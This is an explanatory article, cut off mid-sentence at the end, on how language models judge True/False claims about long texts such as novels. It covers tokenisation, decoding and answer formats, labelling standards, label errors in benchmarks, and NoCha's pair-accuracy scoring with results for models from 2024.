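# True/False claim verification over long documents by language models: answer format, calibration and errors

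## The task and how a language model carries it out

In True/False claim verification, a language model, the type of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, receives a text and one statement about it. The model must answer whether the statement is true or false according to that text. Researchers call the statement a claim and the answer a verdict. The text can run to hundreds of pages, but the verdict is often a single word, which does not show how much of the text was relevant to it or how close the model came to the opposite answer. Much of the research examines how far a verdict can be trusted, and how this depends on the length of the text, the form of the answer and any reasoning before it.

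### One novel and one claim

*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) introduces NoCha, a collection of claims about 67 books, nearly all of them recent novels. The books average 98,587 words, or 127,324 tokens (the small pieces of text that models work with). People who had read the books wrote most of the claims. One claim about the fantasy novel *The Tainted Cup* is that Nusis, despite her professional skill, cannot work out what kind of portal the reagents key from Rona's wooden chest opens. The claim is true because the "key" is the cure for a poison and doesn't open anything.

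The model receives this claim in a prompt that begins with an instruction to answer TRUE only if the statement is "true in its entirety", and FALSE if any part of it is false. The full text of the book follows, then the claim, and then the question of whether the claim is TRUE or FALSE. All of the claim's parts must be true, including that the key comes from Rona's chest and that Nusis fails. The average claim in the collection is 23 tokens long, and the model has to judge it against a text about 5,500 times that length.

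### Tokens and the context window

A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English of four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token. The NoCha books are close to that, at 0.77 words per token. Common words usually have their own token, while rare words are split into several. Cook (2025), in *The difference between tokens and words*, shows "Mangione" splitting into "Mang" and "ione", and "flugelhorn" into four pieces. A novel full of invented names will therefore tend to take up more tokens than its word count suggests. Token counts also differ between models because each model family has its own token vocabulary.

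Spaces and capital letters also affect which token represents a word. The word "world" with a space before it is one token, and "World" at the start of a sentence is another. "True", "TRUE" and "true" are separate entries in a model's vocabulary, though a human reader would take them as the same answer.

The context window is the number of tokens that a model can work with in one request. The instruction, the book, the claim and the model's reply must all fit within it. According to Google's *Long context*, earlier models took only 8,000 tokens, which is about 6 percent of the average NoCha book. Most current Claude models take 1 million, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*, and Google equates that to eight English novels of average length. When a prompt alone is longer than the window, Anthropic's interface returns an error. Software that trims the text without warning instead gives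 the user a verdict on a book with chapters missing. Even when the whole book fits and the model can draw on all of it, the model may still miss the relevant page.

### From probabilities to one word

A language model repeats a single operation. From all the text so far, it computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, set out the steps. The network first produces a score for every token, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function with the name softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If u(i) is the logit of token i, its probability is

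p(i) = exp(u(i)) / Σ exp(u(j)), with the sum running over every token j in the vocabulary.

For example, suppose that after the book, the claim and the question, the logit is 3 for "True", 2 for "False" and 0 for "The" (which might begin a sentence like "The statement is correct"), and that all other tokens score too low to matter. The exponentials are 20.1, 7.4 and 1. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 70.5 percent for "True", 25.9 percent for "False" and 3.5 percent for "The".

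Software still has to pick one token. Greedy decoding, the simplest rule, always picks the most probable one, which here is "True". Sampling, which is more common, picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same model given the same book and claim would answer "False" about one time in four.

A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax. In the example, a temperature of 0.5 raises "True" to 88 percent and lowers "False" to 12 percent, while a temperature of 2 gives them 55 and 33 percent and leaves 12 percent for "The". As the temperature approaches 0, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Karpinska and colleagues set it to 0, which is a sensible choice for a task with one right answer. Google Cloud's *Adjust parameter values* says that responses can still vary slightly between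 runs at that setting. It also gives 1.0 as the default for Google's Gemini models, so a user who doesn't change the setting gets a random draw, which may not be the model's most probable answer.

An answer of "True" looks the same whether the model gave it a probability of 51 percent or 99 percent. A program with access to the probabilities can distinguish the two cases. It can also classify a claim without a written answer if it compares the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next token after the claim. Jurafsky and Martin describe the same method for classifying the sentiment of a sentence by comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative".

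### Why the order of the text matters

Once the software has picked a token, it adds that token to the text, and the model computes the next set of probabilities using only the text so far. Suppose the model begins its reply with a paragraph saying that the key in the chest turned out to be a cure. The probabilities for its verdict then depend on that paragraph as well as the book and the claim, so P(verdict | book, claim) becomes P(verdict | book, claim, explanation). The paragraph can help by putting the relevant facts close to the verdict, but a mistake in it can also make the verdict wrong.

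When the model writes its verdict before its explanation, the explanation cannot change the verdict. The verdict does influence the explanation, because it is part of the text that the model continues. After "True", the most likely continuation is an argument that the claim is true, whatever the book says. A reader who sees only the finished reply may mistake this argument for the basis of the verdict.

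The rule applies inside the prompt too. If the book comes first, the model processes all of it before reaching the claim, although it can draw on both when it gives its verdict. Google nevertheless recommends putting the question after a long text, and the NoCha prompt puts the claim there. This order can lower the price of checking many claims about one book. The processing of the book doesn't depend on the claim, so a provider can store the result and reuse it for the next claim.

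### Four ways of posing the task

The instruction, the book and the claim can stay exactly the same while the form of the reply changes. Four forms are common.

| Form | Wording at the end of the prompt | What comes back | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | "Reply with TRUE or FALSE and nothing else." | TRUE | A verdict that is quick and cheap to collect, with no grounds to check. |
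| Explain-then-answer | "Explain your decision in one paragraph, then give your answer." | The "key" is really a cure, so Nusis finds no portal for it. TRUE | A verdict with stated grounds, which a person can compare with the book. |
| JSON field | "Return an object with the fields explanation and verdict." | {"explanation": "The key is a cure.", "verdict": true} | A record that other software can store, sort and count. |
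| Thinking, then one word | The answer-only wording, sent to a model trained to reason first | Reasoning, often hidden, and then TRUE | A one-word verdict with reasoning behind it, which the user may be unable to see. |

An answer-only prompt keeps the reply to a token or two. With a long document, this saves only a small share of the total tokens, because most of them are in the document itself. Karpinska and colleagues capped replies at 800 tokens, less than 1 percent of the length of their average book. The price per token can differ between input and output, so the reply's share of the cost may be larger.

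When a model explains its reasoning before answering, a program has to find the verdict in the prose. In their template, Karpinska and colleagues instruct the model to put its explanation and its answer between separate pairs of tags, and their program looks for the answer tags first. If that fails, it deletes the text of the claim and the phrase "true or false" from the reply, changes "not true" to "false", and searches for either word. If both appear, the first one counts, and a reply with neither counts as a failure. The reported verdicts therefore depend partly on these rules, which can mislabel a reply that discusses both possibilities before settling on one.

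If the model replies in JSON, a standard notation for data in named fields, a program can find the verdict without searching the reply's text. A developer writes a schema, which lists the fields and the values each may take, and the provider's software makes the reply follow it. The software usually does this by constrained decoding, which blocks at each step every token that would break the required format. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* allows a field to be a Boolean (true or false) or one of a fixed list of values. It also states that the fields come out in the schema's order, and Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* describes the same behaviour. This order matters because if "verdict" comes before "explanation" in the schema, the model produces the verdict first, even though the reply looks like a reasoned answer. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025), an automatic fact-checking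 system, uses the safer order. Its prompt requires up to ten questions with answers from the sources, and the verdict field comes after them.

OpenAI warns that a model constrained to a strict schema may make up values when the input is unrelated to the schema. If the schema requires a Boolean verdict, a user who uploads the wrong book may still get back true or false.

Some models are trained to produce reasoning text, called thinking, before their visible answer. Thinking resembles the explanation in an explain-then-answer reply and can affect the verdict for the same reason, but the prompt doesn't have to request it. OpenAI does not show these tokens as part of the answer but bills them as output, so a one-word reply may cost far more than one word. They also take up room in the context window. On some Claude models the amount of thinking varies from one request to the next, so two claims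 about the same novel may get very different amounts. "Answer-only" is therefore an ambiguous description of an experiment. The same prompt yields an immediate verdict from one model and a verdict after several thousand tokens of reasoning from another, so a comparison between them has to state whether each model used thinking.

### Where people use such verdicts

Checking summaries is perhaps the most direct use of claim verification. A model summarises a long report, then a program takes each sentence of the summary as a claim and prompts a model to check it against the report. *SynClaimEval* (2025), a framework for studying how synthetic training data affects claim verification over long texts, includes a test set of this kind. Grading answers works in much the same way. If a system is asked when a lease ends and answers "31 March", the claim to check against the contract is that the lease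 ends on 31 March.

Developers can also use verdicts to filter training data. A model writes questions and answers, or statements, about a set of documents, and the developers keep only the items that a verifier labels True. People may never check the individual verdicts, and errors then go directly into the next model's training data.

Fact-checking starts with a claim made in public, such as in a speech or a post. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure as three steps: identify the claim, retrieve evidence, and produce a verdict. The last step is the True/False task, except that the claim is checked against the retrieved evidence instead of the novel.

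The research began with short evidence. FEVER, a dataset that James Thorne and colleagues released in 2018, paired claims with sentences from Wikipedia. As context windows grew, researchers could test models on whole books. NoCha did this in 2024, followed in 2025 by *LC-Eval*, which draws on English books from Project Gutenberg and Arabic books from the publisher Hindawi.

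## What "True" and "False" mean for a claim about a text

Calling a claim about a text true can mean that the text states it, that the text implies it without stating it, that it is true in the world whatever the text contains, or that nothing in the text contradicts it. Most claims get the same verdict under all four standards, so the ambiguity in a prompt that asks only for True or False is easy to miss. The invented cases in this table get different verdicts depending on the standard.

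| Text and claim | Stated in the text? | Implied by the whole text? | True in the world? | Free of contradiction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A narrator tells the reader that he was at home on the night of a warehouse fire. A letter near the end of the novel proves that he was at the warehouse and lit it. Claim: he was at home that night. | Yes | No | Does not apply | No |
| A woman comes in from the street and leaves a dripping umbrella in the hall. Claim: it was raining. | No | Yes | Does not apply | Yes |
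| A lease for a flat in Paris. Claim: Paris is the capital of France. | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| An annual report from 2019 names a chief executive who has since left. Claim: she is the chief executive. | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

An unreliable narrator can mislead any checker that searches for a matching sentence, because the novel contains one. To reject the claim, a reader must connect that sentence with the letter that contradicts it. The claim's writer can avoid the problem by attributing the statement to the narrator, as in "the narrator tells the reader that he was at home".

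*FECT* (2025), a study of claims about customer-service conversations, found that people could agree on an implied claim, such as that a customer was satisfied, when particular messages supported it. They disagreed when they had to fill the gap with their own assumptions. Novels rely heavily on implication. *FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024) asked people who had read 26 recent books of fiction to check 3,158 claims from AI-written summaries. The researchers analysed 205 of the claims that readers rejected and found that 50.2 percent required indirect reasoning to refute. A checker that looked only for a sentence stating the opposite would miss those errors.

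Outside knowledge can influence a verdict without anyone noticing. One reader in that study rejected the claim that *Wildfire* is the first book in its series because they knew it was the second, although the book doesn't mention this. Facts about the world also change, so *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) attaches a date to every label in its Japanese benchmark. A claim about who runs a company then keeps its verdict after that person leaves. Adding "according to the 2019 report" to a claim about a document can have the same effect.

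The weakest standard requires only that the text not contradict the claim, so it admits almost any claim the text doesn't address. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, measured how much the choice of standard matters. They collected 900 answers to quiz-style questions, each with a short reference answer. Their human labeller rejected an answer only if it contradicted the reference or contained a false detail, and accepted 499. When a prompt asked for support from the reference, GPT-5.4 rejected 381 of those 499 answers, often because they added something true that the reference didn't mention. When the prompt instead used the human labeller's standard, it rejected only 76, but it also accepted 47 wrong answers, up from 4. Claude Opus 4.7 applied the first prompt very differently from GPT-5.4, rejecting 84 of the 499 acceptable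 answers under it and 54 under the second.

A quiz answer of a few words leaves out far more than a novel does, so the effect is probably smaller for long documents. Valjakka and colleagues also accept that support from the source is often the right standard for tasks such as checking summaries. A claim about a long text can sensibly be called True if the text as a whole states or clearly implies it, but False is harder to define.

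### False if any part is false

Under NoCha's rule that one false part makes the whole claim false, each part in effect gets a 1 if it is true and a 0 if it is false, and the claim gets the lowest of these values:

v(claim) = min(v(part 1), v(part 2), …, v(part n)).

A verdict of True on a compound claim therefore requires checking every part. Compound claims are more likely to be false. If each part has a 95 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, a claim with five parts is true 77 percent of the time and a claim with ten parts 60 percent. A verdict of False doesn't show how much of the claim is wrong. A ten-part claim with one wrong date gets the same verdict as a complete invention, unless the user splits the claim and checks the parts separately.

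Some claims are hard to split this way. The *VERISCORE* paper (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), which presents a method for scoring the factuality of long AI-written answers, discusses the claim that Chuck Norris's victory at a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. He could have won the title and had the reputation without the win having strengthened it, so the link between the two also has to be checked.

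Human labellers do not always apply the strict rule. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, compared people's verdicts on whole summaries with sentence-by-sentence verdicts from five open-weight models. If one sentence of three is wrong, the minimum of the sentence scores is 0 but their average is 0.67. On two of the four benchmarks, the human verdicts tracked the average more closely than the minimum for all five models, and on the other two they did so for three of the five. Model errors could explain some of this pattern, because a single false alarm lowers the minimum to 0. The researchers therefore reviewed by hand 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries people had judged faithful, and confirmed errors in 61. People who judge a long passage as a whole seem to accept "mostly true", so a model that follows the strict instruction will lose points when scored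 against their labels.

Professional fact-checkers use verdicts such as "half true" for mixed claims, but they have no agreed scale, according to *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025). Researchers who need two labels have to convert these verdicts. *CAAFC* (2026), an automated fact-checking system, counts both "partially true" and "misleading" as false. The any-part rule makes partially true claims false, but it doesn't cover misleading claims that are accurate in every part.

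### Two labels or three

A lease that doesn't mention pets neither supports nor contradicts the claim that the tenant may keep a dog. Many benchmarks have a third label for such cases, such as FEVER's "not enough info", and *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) describes the three-way choice between support, refutation and insufficient evidence as the common form of the task. With only two labels, silence usually counts as False. Under this rule, False is the correct answer to both "the lease allows the tenant to keep a dog" and "the lease forbids the tenant to keep a dog". A user who checked only the first claim could easily conclude that the lease bans dogs.

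VeriScore has a prompt for each scheme. In its three-label prompt, a claim is supported if the search results support everything in it and contradict nothing. It is contradicted if some result contradicts a part that no other result supports. It is inconclusive if the results leave a part unverified, if they conflict over a part, or if the claim has no clear subject, such as an unidentified "Emily". The two-label prompt keeps the definition of "supported" and labels every other claim "unsupported".

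The three-label definitions overlap for compound claims. For example, the evidence might give a different year and no place for the claim that Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California. The different year makes the claim "contradicted", and the missing place makes it "inconclusive". The any-part rule would make the label "contradicted", but the prompt doesn't include a rule of precedence.

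Song and colleagues had people label 320 claims with the finer scheme, which gave 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. Merging the last two groups gives 144 "unsupported" claims, of which the evidence contradicted only 6 percent. The researchers then read the full web pages and searched further for 15 of the inconclusive claims. They confirmed one and found weak evidence against another. Contradiction is more common in the benchmark by Niwa and colleagues, which has 250 refuted claims and 559 without enough information. Most claims under a merged False label would still be unrefuted.

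Adding a third label did not reliably help the models. Song and colleagues tested four models with a two-label prompt and a three-label prompt, converted the three-label answers to two labels, and calculated F1 for the unsupported claims. (F1 combines the share of a model's "unsupported" verdicts that are right with the share of unsupported claims that it finds.) With three labels instead of two, F1 fell from 0.758 to 0.681 for Claude 3 Opus, from 0.696 to 0.639 for GPT-4, and from 0.686 to 0.680 for Mixtral, but rose from 0.649 to 0.731 for GPT-4o. These are models from 2024, and the evidence was search snippets, which are much shorter than a book.

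The merged label also seems less reliable. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two annotators rechecked a sample of 300 claims. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 97 percent of VeriScore's "supported" labels but only 65 percent of its "unsupported" ones.

A forced choice can also depend on a very small share of the model's probability. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) used a model that scores each piece of evidence as supporting, contradicting or neutral, with a decision rule that compared only support and contradiction. Of 1,025 claims that lacked enough evidence, the rule labelled 447 supported and 531 contradicted. For one of these claims, the model put 97 percent of the probability on "neutral". The remaining 3 percent split about 55 to 45 in favour of support, so the rule labelled the claim supported. Comparing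 only the probabilities of "True" and "False" carries a similar risk.

Adding a third label is not enough if the model treats a lack of evidence as refutation. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedia articles written by a language model, uses a prompt that allows the verdict "refuted" only if the evidence contains an explicit statement that conflicts with the claim. According to the paper, a model without this rule confuses missing evidence with refutation and inflates the count of false claims.

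### Wrong and debatable labels in benchmarks

All these choices affect the labels researchers use to score models. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined claims from 14 public datasets and found that about 16 percent had a wrong or debatable label. Their scheme had two labels, "attributable" and "not attributable", and the second covered both claims the text contradicts and claims it doesn't mention.

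The researchers first removed statements that nobody could check, such as "Employees have 52 days to accept", which doesn't identify the employees. A language model, shown each statement without its document, filtered out about 42 percent for this reason. The researchers removed another 3 percent that copied the document almost word for word. After balancing the two labels, they had 1,749 claims.

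To avoid reading every claim themselves, they had four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judge each one and give reasons. For 40 percent of the claims, at least one model disagreed with the dataset's label. GPT-4o-mini then checked the reasons for completeness, logical coherence and faithfulness, using a separate prompt for each. Only the 344 cases that passed all three checks went to human review.

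Two of the paper's authors read each case, at about four minutes apiece, and answered two questions: whether the model's reasoning was correct, and whether anything about it was debatable. When both found nothing debatable and agreed on the reasoning, they classed the dataset's label as wrong if the reasoning was correct, and the case as a model error if it was incorrect. They classed the rest as ambiguous, after a second round to remove annotation slips. They found 117 wrong labels, 159 ambiguous claims and 68 model errors. Nearly half of the model errors came from a missed detail in the claim, such as "youngest" in "youngest son", which the any-part rule penalises.

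The 159 ambiguous claims became a dataset called GRAYFACTS. The other 1,590, with corrected labels, became CLEARFACTS. The researchers sorted the ambiguous claims by cause.

| Cause of ambiguity | Share of GRAYFACTS | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 37.7% | The document describes a photographer called Richardson. The claim is about Terry Richardson. |
| Language | 29.6% | A company explains that an offensive tweet was a joke and that it meant no offence. The claim is that it apologised. |
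| Outside knowledge | 20.1% | The document lists the phonetic symbol ɲ. The claim mentions the Spanish ñ, which has that sound. |
| Numbers | 10.1% | The document gives an average weight of 197.9 pounds. The claim is "around 198 pounds". |
| Other | 2.5% | |

The weight example hardly seems ambiguous, and most readers would probably accept it. The category is broad because one annotator's doubt could put a claim in it.

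Seo and colleagues tested 12 language models and MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically to verify claims. Their ranking excludes the four models that had helped find the errors. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, on a scale of 0 to 100. Ranks are in brackets.

| Model | Before cleaning | CLEARFACTS | GRAYFACTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1) | 86.0 (1) | 26.7 (2) |
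| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) | 30.9 (1) |
| o1 | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) | 9.4 (6) |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4) | 82.9 (3) | 8.7 (7) |
| R1-Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7 (5) | 81.7 (4) | 11.1 (4) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.9 (6) | 81.2 (6) | 7.5 (9) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.7 (7) | 79.5 (7) | 10.6 (5) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.9 (8) | 78.1 (8) | 8.2 (8) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 (9) | 67.2 (9) | 13.5 (3) |

MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth. It had been 0.7 points ahead of o1, and after the cleaning it was 4.2 points behind.

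The GRAYFACTS scores are far worse than guessing. Coin flips would score between 33 and 50, depending on the balance of the labels, so a score of 9.4 means o1 consistently disagreed with the labels. It called about 86 percent of these claims attributable, while most of the datasets' labels must have been "not attributable". Seo and colleagues suggest that borderline cases are labelled differently across datasets, but the selection of the claims is probably a larger cause. A claim could enter GRAYFACTS only if a strong model had disagreed with its original label, and the researchers used the original labels as the answer key. Other strong models are likely to disagree with the same labels. The low scores are therefore poor evidence that strong models handle ambiguity worse than Llama 3.1 8B does.

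The instructions also affected the model's answers. The basic prompt accepted claims that the document "strongly implied". A second prompt included nine worked examples and told the model to answer "not attributable" if any information was missing from the document. With that prompt, o1 called only about 60 percent of the GRAYFACTS claims attributable. The examples may explain part of the drop, but the new wording also moved the standard from "implied" towards "stated".

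The new ranking has a milder form of the same selection problem. Every correction started with one of four large language models disagreeing with a label, so label errors that only MiniCheck would have exposed stayed in the data. But two people had to endorse each correction, so the whole change in rank is unlikely to be an artefact. Seo and colleagues also warn against applying the 16 percent figure to the original datasets, because they had filtered and rebalanced the claims first.

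On the cleaned data, the prompt with examples improved 11 of the 12 language models, and o1 scored highest at 88.7. MiniCheck was weakest on claims that combine several facts. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on a standard inference dataset scored 81.1, and adding 25,200 synthetic multi-fact claims to its training data raised its score to 83.8.

Wrong labels can spread from one benchmark to the next. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found old errors reappearing unchanged in later benchmarks, sometimes in many variants of the same item. Eleven of the 14 datasets in *Verifying the Verifiers* came from one earlier collection, which other researchers also use.

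### Whether an ambiguous claim should get a binary label

Forcing a choice between True and False is practical because many uses end in a two-way decision. An editor who checks a summary, for example, must keep a sentence or cut it. Two labels also make scores easier to compare, because every model has to answer every claim and the score for guessing is known. If "not enough information" is available, a cautious model can choose it for the hard claims, and researchers must decide how heavily to penalize a refusal compared with an error. Conversely, CAAFC can answer "unverifiable", and each such answer counts as a mistake on datasets with only two labels.

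More labels also create more borderline cases. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested models on a benchmark with a fourth label, "conflicting evidence". The extra label made the task more ambiguous, and the models chose "refutes" too often.

On the other hand, the lease example shows that a third label can give users information they need, since a tenant would act differently if the lease banned something than if it didn't mention it. There is also some evidence that models' internal activity reflects this difference. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) examined 16 open models as they processed true statements, false statements, and statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." The statements about invented things produced a signal distinct from those for true and false statements.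 The experiment tested knowledge from training, so the result may not carry over to claims about a document in the prompt.

A third label, "not enough information", would be a poor fit for the claim about the company that called its tweet a joke, because the document contains all the relevant information and readers differ over what counts as an apology. A graded label, which records how many of several people accept the claim, would fit better. If six readers in ten see an apology, a model that answers True with 60 percent confidence reflects their judgments well, but a binary key would mark it only right or wrong. The usual ways of combining judgments discard this information. When annotators split between "supported" and "not enough information", Niwa and colleagues keep "supported", because that judgment comes with evidence. This is reasonable if one annotator found a passage that the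 others overlooked, but it hides real differences of interpretation.

The main objection to graded labels for long texts is cost. Kim and colleagues paid each reader $200 to check the claims from five summaries of one book, which took about 11 hours, and most claims still got only one reader's judgment. A cheaper compromise is to record separately whether the text supports the claim and whether it contradicts it. Researchers can merge these labels later if they need a binary score, but they can't tell from a plain False whether the text contradicts the claim or just doesn't support it.

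Binary labels work well when the claims suit them. In NoCha, each false claim conflicts with a true claim about the same event, so claims that the book doesn't address are rarely an issue. Two of the authors also reviewed every pair and resolved the ones that seemed subjective. Karpinska and colleagues report that new readers who checked a sample agreed with 148 of 152 labels. Such selection makes the test cleaner than ordinary use. When Kim and colleagues tested models as checkers, they left out claims that had partial support or that readers couldn't verify. Those made up 7 percent of the claims from Claude 3 Opus's summaries and 20 percent of those from Mixtral's, and a user who wants a summary checked would need a verdict on them too.

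## Minimal pairs and pair accuracy

The simplest way to score True/False verdicts is accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, but it makes weak models look better than they are. When half the claims are true, random guessing gets 50 percent on average, and always answering "False" gets exactly 50 percent. When the labels are unbalanced, a constant answer can score higher. In *PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025), a model has to decide whether each of 795 invented backstories for characters in 13 novels is consistent with the book. Annotators judged 434 of them consistent, so always answering "consistent" is right 54.6 percent of the time.

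A correct verdict also counts fully toward accuracy when it is based on a misreading. For example, a model that missed a scene may reject every claim about it and be marked correct on those that happen to be false.

### Scoring claims in pairs

Both problems are smaller when each true claim has a false partner. A minimal pair consists of a true and a false claim about the same event that differ only in the false detail. On the NoCha website, the false partner of the claim about Nusis and the reagents key in *The Tainted Cup* is that she can use her professional skill to work out what kind of portal the key opens. The model judges the two claims in separate requests, each with the full text of the book. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model calls the true claim True and the false claim False.

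In an example from Karpinska and colleagues, one model labelled both claims of a pair false. It rejected the true claim because it denied that a certain key had come from Rona's wooden chest. When it correctly rejected the false claim, which puts the key in the same chest, it raised no objection to that detail. Plain accuracy would give this pair half marks even though the two replies contradict each other, while pair accuracy gives it none.

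The score for guessing is lower too. Suppose a program ignores the claim and answers True with probability q. It gets a true claim right with probability q and a false one with probability 1 − q, so it gets both right with probability

q × (1 − q).

Answering True or False at random with equal probability gets both claims right in 25 percent of pairs on average, the most that blind guessing can achieve. Answering True at random 80 percent of the time gets both right in 16 percent of pairs, and always answering True gets both right in none.

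A model may score below 25 percent in pair accuracy because it misread the book, or because it understood a fair amount of it but gave one verdict so often that it rarely got both halves of a pair right. Researchers call this tendency to favor one verdict answer bias. Telling the two causes apart requires knowing which verdicts the model gave in the pairs it failed.

### How readers wrote the claims

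Karpinska and colleagues chose the books for NoCha by recruiting 18 freelancers and five volunteers, three of them coauthors of the paper, and asking which novels from 2023 and 2024 they had read. A model is less likely to have learned the plot of a recent novel during training. The collection has 63 recent novels, plus four classics that serve as a public sample.

For each pair, the reader wrote a true claim and then a false one about the same thing, so that confirming one meant rejecting the other, and briefly explained the labels. New recruits practised by writing a true partner for a model-written false claim, and the researchers kept these pairs if they passed review. About 30 percent of the pairs contain one model-written claim. Most readers wrote six to ten pairs an hour, at $3 to $5 a pair. The 1,001 pairs and the checks on them cost $3,330 in total.

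New readers confirmed 148 of 152 labels (97.4 percent), but this figure counts single claims, while the models' scores count pairs. If the 152 claims made up 76 complete pairs, the four disagreements fell in two to four of them, so the readers' pair accuracy was between 94.7 and 97.4 percent. The choice of measure hardly matters for people, because they made so few errors, but it matters a great deal for a model that gets a quarter of its claims wrong.

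### Results in 2024

The researchers tested six closed models and five open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. GPT-4o had the highest pair accuracy at 55.8 percent, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 49.4 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 48.1 percent. The best open-weight model, Cohere's Command R, got 22.5 percent with a prompt that asked only for the verdict and 19.6 percent with one that asked for an explanation first.

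Some of these models had near-perfect scores on an older kind of test, the needle in a haystack, in which researchers hide an unrelated sentence in a long text and ask the model to find it. At 128,000 tokens, GPT-4 Turbo scored 100 percent and Command R 98 percent. A slightly different version of GPT-4 Turbo had a pair accuracy of 40.2 percent on NoCha. The evidence for a claim about a novel is part of the story, so it doesn't stand out from the surrounding text the way an unrelated sentence does.

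To see where the difficulty lay, readers sorted 121 pairs from eight books by evidence scope, meaning how much of the text a person needs in order to judge the claim. One or two sentences were enough for 15 pairs, 48 needed a longer passage, and 58 needed the book as a whole. The closed models' pooled pair accuracy fell as the scope widened:

| Evidence scope | Pairs right / attempted | Pair accuracy |
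|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 49 / 82 | 59.8% |
| A longer passage | 101 / 212 | 47.6% |
| The whole book | 104 / 250 | 41.6% |

The direction is plausible, but the samples are small. The 82 attempts in the top row are several models' attempts at the same 15 pairs, so a few odd claims could change that figure a lot. The six-point gap between passages and whole books could be due to chance even if every attempt had been independent. The low score for single sentences is perhaps more surprising, since those pairs only required the model to find one or two lines and read them correctly.

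### Recovering all four outcomes

A model can get both claims in a pair right, call both True, call both False, or get both wrong. Karpinska and colleagues report only the first outcome directly, but they also report how many true claims and how many false claims each model got right, so the other three can be calculated by subtraction.

Let N be the number of pairs, T the number of true claims the model got right, F the number of false claims it got right, and R the number of pairs with both right. A true claim that the model got right belongs either to a pair with both right or to a pair where it called both True. The same reasoning applies to false claims, so

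both called True = T − R,

both called False = F − R,

reversed = N − T − F + R.

GPT-4o judged 617 pairs. It labeled 478 true claims and 468 false claims correctly, and got both claims right in 344 pairs. It therefore called both claims True in 478 − 344 = 134 pairs and both False in 468 − 344 = 124 pairs, and reversed the two labels in the remaining 15. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 937 pairs. It labeled 518 true claims and 782 false claims correctly, and got both claims right in 384 pairs. It therefore called both claims True in 134 pairs and both False in 398, and reversed the labels in 21. The table also includes four other models.

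| Model | Pairs | Both right | Both called True | Both called False | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 617 | 344 (55.8%) | 134 (21.7%) | 124 (20.1%) | 15 (2.4%) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 937 | 463 (49.4%) | 307 (32.8%) | 143 (15.3%) | 24 (2.6%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 937 | 384 (41.0%) | 134 (14.3%) | 398 (42.5%) | 21 (2.2%) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 617 | 248 (40.2%) | 105 (17.0%) | 238 (38.6%) | 26 (4.2%) |
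| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 515 | 176 (34.2%) | 90 (17.5%) | 226 (43.9%) | 23 (4.5%) |
| Command R | 445 | 87 (19.6%) | 177 (39.8%) | 148 (33.3%) | 33 (7.4%) |

These models mostly failed by giving both claims the same verdict, which accounts for 258 of GPT-4o's 273 failed pairs and 532 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 553. They reversed the two verdicts less often than their error rates alone would predict. If errors on the two claims were independent, GPT-4o would have reversed about 34 pairs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 69.

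When a model gave the two claims different verdicts, both verdicts were nearly always correct (344 of 359 pairs, or 96 percent, for GPT-4o and 384 of 405, or 95 percent, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet). The gap between these two models in the ranking comes almost entirely from how often they gave different verdicts. Someone who can write both versions of a claim, knowing that exactly one is true, can therefore put each to the model separately and trust the result more if the verdicts differ. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, this method would have given no answer for more than half the pairs.

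Pair accuracy below chance does not necessarily mean that a model misread the text. Command R's pair accuracy was 19.6 percent, worse than random guessing, but it judged 499 of 890 individual claims correctly (56.1 percent), which is better than guessing. It gave the two claims different verdicts in 120 pairs and got at least 87 of those pairs right, compared with the 60 expected from guessing. The model had used some information from the books, but its pair accuracy was low because it gave both claims the same verdict in nearly three-quarters of the pairs.

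The subtraction is valid only if every reply contains a usable verdict. For Gemma-10M, the weakest model in the test, it gives 560 reversed pairs out of 1,001, which is implausibly high. More likely, many of the replies contained no verdict and counted as failures. Karpinska and colleagues note that open-weight models struggled to follow the full prompt.

### Bounds on pair accuracy

Many papers report accuracy on true and false claims separately and leave out the number of pairs with both right. Pair accuracy is then unknown, but it has limits. If t is the accuracy on true claims and f the accuracy on false claims, both as fractions, then

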